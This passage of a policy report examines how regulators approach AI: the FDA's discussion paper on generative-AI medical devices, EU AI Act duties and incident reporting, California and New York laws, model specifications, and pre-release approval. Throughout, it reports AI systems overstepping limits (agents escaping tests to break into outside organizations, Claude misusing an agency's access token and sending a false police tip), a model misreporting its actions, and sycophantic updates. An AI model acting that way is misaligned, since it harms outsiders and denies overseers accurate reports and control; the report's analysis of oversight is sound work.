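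Developers can also search records of what their models have done. After the four security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, including those from tests and training. Software flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had found only three of the four, because it missed a set of records from exercises with internet access.

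## How is the FDA approaching devices built on general-purpose models?

The FDA has not yet set rules for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency suggests testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, and repeating the tests after a change. It has not decided what should happen when an outside supplier changes the model inside a device.

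The paper isn't guidance or draft guidance. The FDA says the paper neither proposes a change in policy nor addresses whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FDA regulates medical devices, not generative AI itself, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared. A general-purpose model therefore needs no authorization of its own. A company that builds one into a device must show that the finished product is safe and effective with the instructions, filters and tools that patients or doctors will use. Some health software isn't a device, and the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA has not explained which generative AI functions count as devices.

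### A risk grid and an exam

The FDA would first place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. The least independent functions give general information, followed by those that direct someone to do something, those that act under a clinician's supervision, and those that act alone. The other axis measures how severe the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output.

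Two of the FDA's examples show why it wants both axes. A chatbot that tells a patient whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain only gives advice, but wrong advice could be fatal. Mistakes would usually do less harm in a program that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, even though it acts alone. Covington points out that the FDA has not said what level of scrutiny would apply to each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to its existing risk classes.

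The FDA would judge independence by what an output does rather than how the maker words it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less of an instruction. A conversation can begin with general information and drift into instructions for the patient, so the FDA would consider how whole conversations are likely to go.

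The next step is benchmarking, which means running the device through a large set of prepared cases. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that suit its device:

| Group | What the tests would measure |
|---|---|
| Safety (3 elements) | Recognizing emergencies; staying within the device's scope; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency (4) | Medical knowledge; gathering and analyzing information; calculations such as doses; communication |
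| Generalizability (2) | Consistent results when testers repeat or reword a question; performance for different groups of patients |
| Agentic competence (1) | Planning and carrying out several steps safely |

Testers would check whether a device stays in scope by trying to trick it with hidden instructions, emotional pressure and long conversations that drift off topic. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate questions. The agentic element applies to devices that use tools or take a series of actions. It includes noticing when a tool returns an error and stopping for a human check before doing anything irreversible.

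Good results on prepared cases may not carry over to a clinic, so the FDA would add "clinical confirmation". Innolitics lists five forms, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. The maker runs the device on past inputs from real patients.
2. A hospital runs it on current patients but hides the outputs from the staff (a "shadow deployment").
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians review how the device handled real cases.
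5. Researchers run a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial.

Not every device would need the last of these. General-purpose models can often detect when they are being tested, so a shadow deployment is especially useful for them because its inputs come from real care. But it can't show how a patient would have responded to the device's advice, since nobody acts on that advice.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

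The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmark periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, though someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

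Innolitics strongly favors this exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would have predicted. These are good arguments for monitoring, but they don't show that it can replace much of the earlier testing. Suppose a device gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 1,000, and clinicians review 500 conversations a month. The chance that they see no dangerous answer in the first month is about 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰). During that time, every patient who uses the device is exposed to the fault.

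Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction. The agency has said before that data collected after a device is sold could fill some gaps, but in her experience it has been reluctant to rely on such data. She adds that the FDA may need new legal authority to carry out its monitoring ideas.

### Testing a changed device again

The benchmark could also help with updates. After changing the model, the prompts, the filters or the way the device looks up information, the maker would rerun the same tests and compare the results with the original ones. Unlike the European compute test, this covers changes that involve no training. If the maker of the medicines chatbot rewrote its system prompt to make the chatbot recommend doses, the dosing tests would be the obvious ones to repeat.

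Comparing an updated chatbot with the original is hard partly because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. A chatbot that recognizes 475 of 500 emergencies in its original test might score 470 one day and 478 the next without any update. The maker would need to run each case several times and decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. A total score can also hide a serious failure. If an update makes the chatbot miss six strokes that it used to catch, but catch eight more cases of other kinds, its score rises to 477.

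A new model's score on a public benchmark can also rise without any improvement in its medical ability, because its training data may include the test questions, a problem known as contamination. The FDA acknowledges this risk, according to Innolitics.

Doctors can't read thousands of answers after every update, so makers may use a second AI model as a judge, and that model can change too. The FDA seems open to this if the judge is independent of both the device maker and the developer of the model the device is built on. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that such judges can be unreliable. In one study of a pediatric system, AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of programs that write medical notes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected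 errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

When an AI judge scores a device, an update to the judge's underlying model can change the score even if the device hasn't changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest having the judge regularly grade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labeled. If its grades on those cases shift, the judge has changed. They also want independent assessors to compare the new and old versions of a device on cases that nobody used during development.

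### Why change plans fit badly

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has to describe each change in advance. A company can do this if it plans to retrain its own image classifier on more scans. But a company that uses another company's general-purpose model may not know when the next version will arrive, how the supplier trained it, or what it will do differently. Hall Render notes that changes to prompts and retrieval are also hard to specify in advance.

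A maker could propose a plan that allows any new version of the model, as long as the device passes the original benchmark. Such a plan would barely define the change, even though it defines the test precisely. It would also assume that the benchmark covers every way the new model might be worse. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o before its April 2025 update looked good partly because none of them measured flattery. A narrower plan might work better, such as one that allows only minor versions of the same model and requires a shadow deployment for each. The FDA is asking which approaches would be suitable and has not endorsed either of these.

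### When the supplier changes the model

Many devices will connect over the internet to a model running on the supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces the model, the device may give different advice even though its maker has changed nothing. The FDA would still hold the maker responsible for the finished device. It asks how makers could detect and respond to such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls.

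The supplier could promise by contract to give notice of updates, keep old versions available and help investigate incidents. The most useful technical control is probably to keep the device on one version of the model until the device's maker has tested the replacement. This works only as long as the supplier keeps running the old version, and it can delay improvements, including fixes for dangerous faults.

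If the model has no fixed version, the device maker has to detect changes on its own. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. Patients could still use the changed device for most of a day before the test ran, and the test would catch only the kinds of failure it measured. The maker would then need a way to respond, such as returning to the old version or switching the function off. European trading firms face a similar problem with algorithms they buy, and ESMA expects them to be able to stop the software without the supplier's consent. The FDA could ask the same of device makers, who could comply without the supplier's cooperation.

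### Master files and the reasons not to file

The FDA's main idea for involving suppliers is the foundation model device master file. A model's developer would voluntarily send the agency confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to the FDA's practice with drugs. A gel capsule manufacturer may want to keep the capsule's ingredients secret from the drug companies that buy it, but the FDA needs to know them.

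A file on a general-purpose model could describe its design, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own device is safe. If 20 companies used the same model, the FDA could examine the shared information once.

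The weakness is that developers may not file. The FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Confidentiality would keep competitors from seeing the files, but developers would still have to prepare them and keep them current, while device makers would get most of the benefit. Promising to announce every update could also slow down a company that releases new versions often, mostly for customers outside medicine.

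Innolitics thinks developers might volunteer the information to attract device makers as customers, which could happen if a file made clearance noticeably faster. However, the FDA plans to judge the finished device, so a maker with good test results might not need a file and would then have little reason to demand one from its supplier. A file would help most when a developer reveals little and changes its models without notice, but such a developer would also be the least likely to provide one.

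Developers would have a stronger reason to file information about their models with the FDA if the agency refused to clear higher-risk devices without certain facts about the model. Device makers would then have to choose developers willing to provide those facts. This could improve the evidence for those devices, but it might also leave makers with few models to choose from.

### What the comments asked for

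The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents both device makers and model developers, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs. It opposes using them as a new classification system, and wants objective criteria with worked examples. Otherwise, it argues, similar devices could end up in different places on the grid, and makers might design products to stay just inside a boundary instead of reducing risk. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency", which could imply that a device has human-like ability.

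The Chamber and the FDA differ somewhat on devices for patients. The FDA suggests that these devices may carry more serious consequences because patients often can't tell when an answer is wrong. The Chamber doesn't want the FDA to presume this, and says the FDA should focus on whether adequate safeguards apply to an output before it influences a clinical decision. It would consider how urgent the situation is and whether a qualified person reviews the output. For a chatbot that tells a patient at home to change a dose tonight, the two approaches would probably lead to the same conclusion.

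Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is reasonable for a doctor who can't inspect the software. But a device maker could make much the same argument about the model's supplier, which knows far more about it.

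Patients and device companies also sent comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients had called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules, Healthcare Dive reported. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, the device industry's association, had also argued that the FDA's powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. If companies resist new monitoring duties, the FDA will find it hard to justify asking for less evidence before sale.

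Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance several years later. The agency authorized the first change plans as early as 2020, before Congress had given it explicit authority, and it may again decide on individual devices before it writes general rules.

### UpDoc: a language model with a narrow job

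The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, through the 510(k) route on December 23, 2025 (K253281), less than three months after receiving the application. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the company announced the clearance in June 2026 and said the app uses large language models to talk to patients. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* doesn't mention a language model and refers only to a "Conversation Service".

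A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for adjusting them. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking. Separate software with fixed rules, not the language model, then calculates the next dose. The law firm Steptoe also describes this division between conversation and dosing. One adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

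Because of this design, UpDoc could qualify as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without a chat function. The company tested the software and checked that patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. After the discussion paper appeared, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". UpDoc seems to be an exception, though its clearance is weak evidence that the FDA would accept a language model that makes medical decisions.

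The conversation can still affect the dose. If the app records a spoken blood sugar reading of 110 as 210, the dosing software will calculate correctly from the wrong number. With the 20% limit, the dose for a patient on 30 units could rise to no more than 36 at that adjustment. Like a pre-trade control, the limit reduces the harm from an error without anyone having to predict its cause.

UpDoc's clearance includes a PCCP that lets the company change default settings, add insulin products and dosing features, redesign the screens, and add ways to enter data. The dosing rules must remain deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Data from a new source must exactly match what a patient would have entered by hand.

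The published plan does not list replacing the language model. If UpDoc or its supplier changes the model, the company would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether the change needs a new submission.

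## Which AI laws govern what a model does, and which govern what its users do?

Few AI laws set a standard for how a model must behave. The European Union and California require developers of the most advanced models to assess them for certain dangerous behavior and report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. But all three largely let developers decide what behavior is acceptable. Rules about use are often more definite, because a legislature can name an application and ban it.

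### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, explain that a model becomes part of a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4o was one of the models inside it. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, but a general-purpose model doesn't have one, so lawmakers wrote a separate chapter for these models. A company that builds its own model into its own system must follow both sets of rules.

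The strictest rules for models cover "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

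Everyday misbehavior can fall outside these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and proposed delivering products in person. It ran the business badly but posed no systemic risk. Most of the Act's other requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which may not include an agent like this one.

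### Which systemic risks concern the model itself

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that explains how providers can meet the Article 55 duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the wider code it belongs to, but Meta has not. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

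Signatories must assess at least four risks. The Code doesn't sort them into behavior and use, so the last column is an interpretation:

| Risk | What could go wrong | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons | User conduct |
| Cyber offence | A model makes large, sophisticated attacks easier | User conduct |
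| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Model behavior |
| Harmful manipulation | Someone uses a model to distort the beliefs of many people or of powerful decision-makers, or the model does so itself | Both |

Some events don't fit these categories neatly. The cyber category mainly covers models that help malicious people, but in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations that nobody had told them to attack. A provider that studied only what criminals might do with its model could have missed this risk.

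The Code also tells signatories to consider a model's "propensities", or behavioral tendencies. One of these is "lawlessness", acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. Claude arguably did this when it used a state agency's access token to avoid paying for data. The definition is close to a legal standard for behavior, but the Code lists lawlessness as a possible source of systemic risk and doesn't prohibit it.

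A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria that it sets itself and must justify. For the four risks in the table, it must define risk levels based on the model's capabilities, and it may also include the model's propensities, or what it tends to do. Because propensities are optional, a new version that has the same skills as the old one but follows instructions less faithfully could stay at the same level.

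### When a safety report needs an update

Each signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases a model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It resembles the safety case for a self-driving vehicle, with the useful addition of this list.

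The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Examples in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, include further training, access to more tools, more computing power for each answer, and a material change in how people use the model. A serious incident or near miss can also count, even if it involved another company's similar model.

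If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and updated report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed.

These rules cover changes that fall outside the EU's compute test for modifiers. If a developer let its model run commands on customers' servers, it would have to consider whether the new tool undermines its safety argument, even though the change takes no extra training. An update that makes a model flatter its users is a harder case, because the developer might reasonably conclude that flattery has no bearing on its argument about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The AI Office might then not learn of the change until the next six-monthly report.

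### What counts as a reportable incident

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
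| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The involvement can be indirect, and the company must report even a suspected link if it is reasonably likely. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must analyze the cause, covering the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

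These categories don't depend on whether a person or the model caused the harm. A provider has five days to report a serious cyberattack whether a criminal directed the model or the model chose the target. This is sensible because investigators may not know at first which happened.

The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify, since it caused no serious harm. Even if it had caused serious harm, the reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered the tip, 72 days after Claude sent it. OpenAI would have had to report GPT-4o's flattery only if it had reason to suspect that the flattery had seriously harmed someone, for example by worsening a mental illness.

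### The Commission's powers

The duties on providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models released before the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Christoph describes three main powers of the Commission. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web adds that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation.

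*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights and source code when evaluating it, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record the tests. Otherwise the company could see the test questions and might use them to prepare its next model.

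In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Legally, these powers go well beyond reading a company's own account of its model, but few people are available to use them. Christoph describes the unit that oversees these models as small and cites a report recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

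### The first inquiries and the research exemption

The summer break-ins led to the first serious use of these powers. By July 31, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission says its first requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

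Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says it has only requested information so far and is assessing the replies.

It isn't clear whether the Act covers the incidents (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction over the incidents.

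There are also good arguments that the rules apply before release. Article 55 requires providers to address risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Signatories to the Code are also expected to manage risks during development, both before and after release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

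The exclusion also doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to run their tests in isolation, but the agents reached real computers. A court would have to decide whether the companies' intention or the actual result matters more. The companies' argument would be weaker for any model that was already on the market when they tested it.

If the exemption applies, the Commission could act on a model's behavior after release but not on the same behavior in the developer's laboratory before release. That would leave a large gap, because an agent with internet access can harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

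### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a transparency law. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it imposes the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. The report must list the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use, and summarize the developer's risk assessments.

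SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers user conduct, such as getting expert help from a model with a biological weapon. It also covers model behavior, such as escaping the developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, list SB 53 among several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control.

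Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-ins would probably not qualify in California, since they hurt nobody physically. Under the EU's Code, however, developers have five days to report a serious cyberattack.

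Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own published framework. This makes the voluntary promises in the framework enforceable. But the law does not set a standard for how a model should behave, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

New York came closer to setting a standard of its own. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When the governor signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that dropped this ban and made the act similar to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

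The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would go further by requiring developers to put advanced models through a federal testing program before deployment. The White House, by contrast, issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an order can't repeal a state law by itself.

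### Rules about use

The AI Act also bans some practices. These include systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and systems that unfairly score people in ways that threaten their rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The bans depend on how a system is used, so a company could use the same general-purpose model legally to summarize letters and illegally to score citizens.

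One of the Act's transparency rules is unusual because it specifies how a system must behave. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, which anyone can test by starting a conversation. It is much harder to write an equally clear rule for when an agent should stop and ask permission.

Enforcement is divided too. The AI Office enforces the bans and transparency rules when one company provides both the model and the system, while national authorities handle most other systems. If a small company builds a manipulative chatbot on another developer's model, a national authority would deal with the chatbot and the AI Office would deal with the model.

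Developers' own usage policies typically prohibit customers from using a model for fraud, weapons development or child sexual abuse material, and a developer can suspend the accounts of people who break them. Such a policy is a contract with the customer, so it doesn't require anything of the model. Suspending a user's account would not have addressed Claude's false police tip, because no user had asked for it.

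The two kinds of rule can still support each other. The Code suggests that signatories collect information about breaches of their usage restrictions as part of monitoring a model. If thousands of people get the same prohibited help, the model's refusals aren't working, so the problem lies with the model as well as its users.

### Model specifications as a standard

A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its model is meant to behave. It may require the model to be honest, to follow the developer's rules over a user's, and to refuse certain requests. Unlike a usage policy, it lets outsiders compare the model's behavior with what the developer intended.

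In Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert proposed making such documents mandatory. Only OpenAI had published one at the time. He argues that a specification is detailed enough to guide an audit but not too technical for most readers, and that publishing it reveals few trade secrets. He thinks it is more useful than the list of principles a developer uses in training, because a model trained on a principle may not end up following it.

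Lambert would use specifications to separate two kinds of misuse. In the first, a user gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent, for instance with a cleverly worded prompt. In the second, a user exploits behavior the developer intended. If the second kind became common, he thinks the developer could reasonably bear more of the liability. He would begin with audits and transparency, and isn't convinced that the law needs special liability rules for what a specification contains.

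A regulator could use the same comparison when nobody has misused the model. OpenAI's specification discouraged flattery, so the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 failed to meet the company's own standard. But xAI deliberately gave Grok its instruction about "politically incorrect" claims. A regulator that objected to the resulting posts would have to challenge xAI's decision, because the model did what the company wanted.

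Comparing a model's behavior with its specification works only if the specification is precise. An instruction to "be helpful but careful" is so vague that a model can hardly violate it. A regulator that checked only for consistency would also have no grounds to object if a developer wrote a permissive specification, or deleted a rule after its model broke it.

The EU's Code already contains part of Lambert's idea. A Model Report must include the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt. Updated reports must also log changes, so the AI Office should notice if a rule disappears. But the Code doesn't directly require the model to follow its specification, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

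### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two tests of model behavior. One measured whether the model stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. A model that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did is especially hard to supervise, since people often rely on its account to find mistakes.

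After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat faults in behavior as reasons to block a launch, and the Astra decision is good evidence that it now does, at least sometimes. But a model's behavior can still decline gradually if a company compares each new version only with the previous one, as can happen with updated medical devices.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. A signatory to the EU's Code must hold back a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, but OpenAI would still have chosen the criteria. If OpenAI had decided that Astra's results were good enough, SB 53 would have required it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, but not to reach a particular score on either test.

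## Should the law regulate the model, its use or its developer?

People who want new rules for AI disagree about what the rules should apply to. Some want a regulator to approve each advanced model before release. Others would regulate what people do with models, or the companies that develop them. Still others would rely on lawsuits or give AI agents legal duties of their own. Rules on developers are most likely to cover behavior that no user chose, but they need to include a way to examine particular models.

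### Approving models before release

Under an "FDA for AI", a developer would have to convince a government agency that its model was safe before releasing it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for a system like this in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026).

The best argument for approval is that it forces companies to produce evidence. Before the FDA existed, much of the drug industry was as opaque as AI companies are now, according to a memo from the AI Now Institute, a research group, summarizing a discussion among experts on the FDA and AI. Because companies had to test and document their drugs, a field of expertise developed around how drugs work. The FDA has the most influence before a drug goes on sale, when the company can't earn anything from it without the agency's consent.

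The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends requiring approval for foundation models before release, with the burden of proof on developers and audits by outsiders. In high-risk fields, a second regulator would also have to approve the finished application. The institute recommends funding AI regulators at a level comparable to regulators in other safety-critical industries, such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has more than 1,000 staff.

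Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that the companies racing to release models also decide whether those models are safe. Drug companies also run their own trials, but the FDA sets the rules and judges the results. Under an approval system, an agency would have decided whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, instead of OpenAI.

The experts in AI Now's discussion were less confident than the Ada Lovelace Institute that approval suits base models. They thought the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, whose safety and benefits a regulator can test. It may be impossible to list a base model's possible harms in advance.

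### What approval assumes

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Many rules have only one of these parts. If a rule requires only tests, a company can still release a product that did badly in them.

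Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, identify the conditions that make approval workable for drugs, and find that advanced AI meets them only partly:

| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that its developer and customers keep modifying |
| Identifiable companies | A sponsor submits each drug | Few developers at present, but many companies that adapt their models |
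| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, that researchers can count | Some harms that nobody has imagined, and others with no known probability |
| Visible testing | The regulator can follow the trials | Developers test privately and document the results inconsistently |
| Visible development | Doctors and insurers make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need data centers that others may notice, but small modifications are easy to hide |

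Carpenter and Ezell think the most important obstacle may be that the risks aren't well defined. Testers can try to provoke dangerous behavior, but they tend to try what they have already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

An unreleased model can also be more dangerous than an unapproved drug on a shelf, because somebody could steal it. The agents that broke into outside organizations in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests, so an approval requirement that applied only at release could have come too late. A regulator might also have to approve some training and testing, which would make the system far more intrusive.

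Approval also does not guarantee good evidence afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

Despite this, Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible for AI. The United States couldn't veto most new drugs until the 1930s and didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962, and these rules depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Carpenter suggests that governments could try parts of the system without creating a whole agency. This is sensible if early mistakes are small, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could come before regulators have learned enough.

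### How much delay is too much?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) objects that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, whereas AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. Delay can also kill people. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and the article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials tend to be too cautious because they are blamed for harmful drugs but rarely for late ones. The article adds that large companies can afford a long review better than small ones, and that requiring developers to get permission for software that produces speech may violate the US Constitution.

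Comparing years with months is misleading, because the drug figure includes research and trials as well as the FDA's review. Even so, the article's figures imply that a five-month review, which is typical for AI medical devices on the 510(k) route, would take up a third to a half of a model's life. A 30-day review would take up 7% to 10%.

Even with a faster review, the agency would have to decide what "safe" means for a model with countless uses, which might tutor a child in one conversation and look for security flaws in the next. The agency could limit its review to a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control. But then its approval would be no evidence that a model doesn't flatter users or send false tips to the police.

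The US government has sent mixed signals about requiring approval for AI models. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that developers might have to wait to release models until they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order President Trump signed in June only asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

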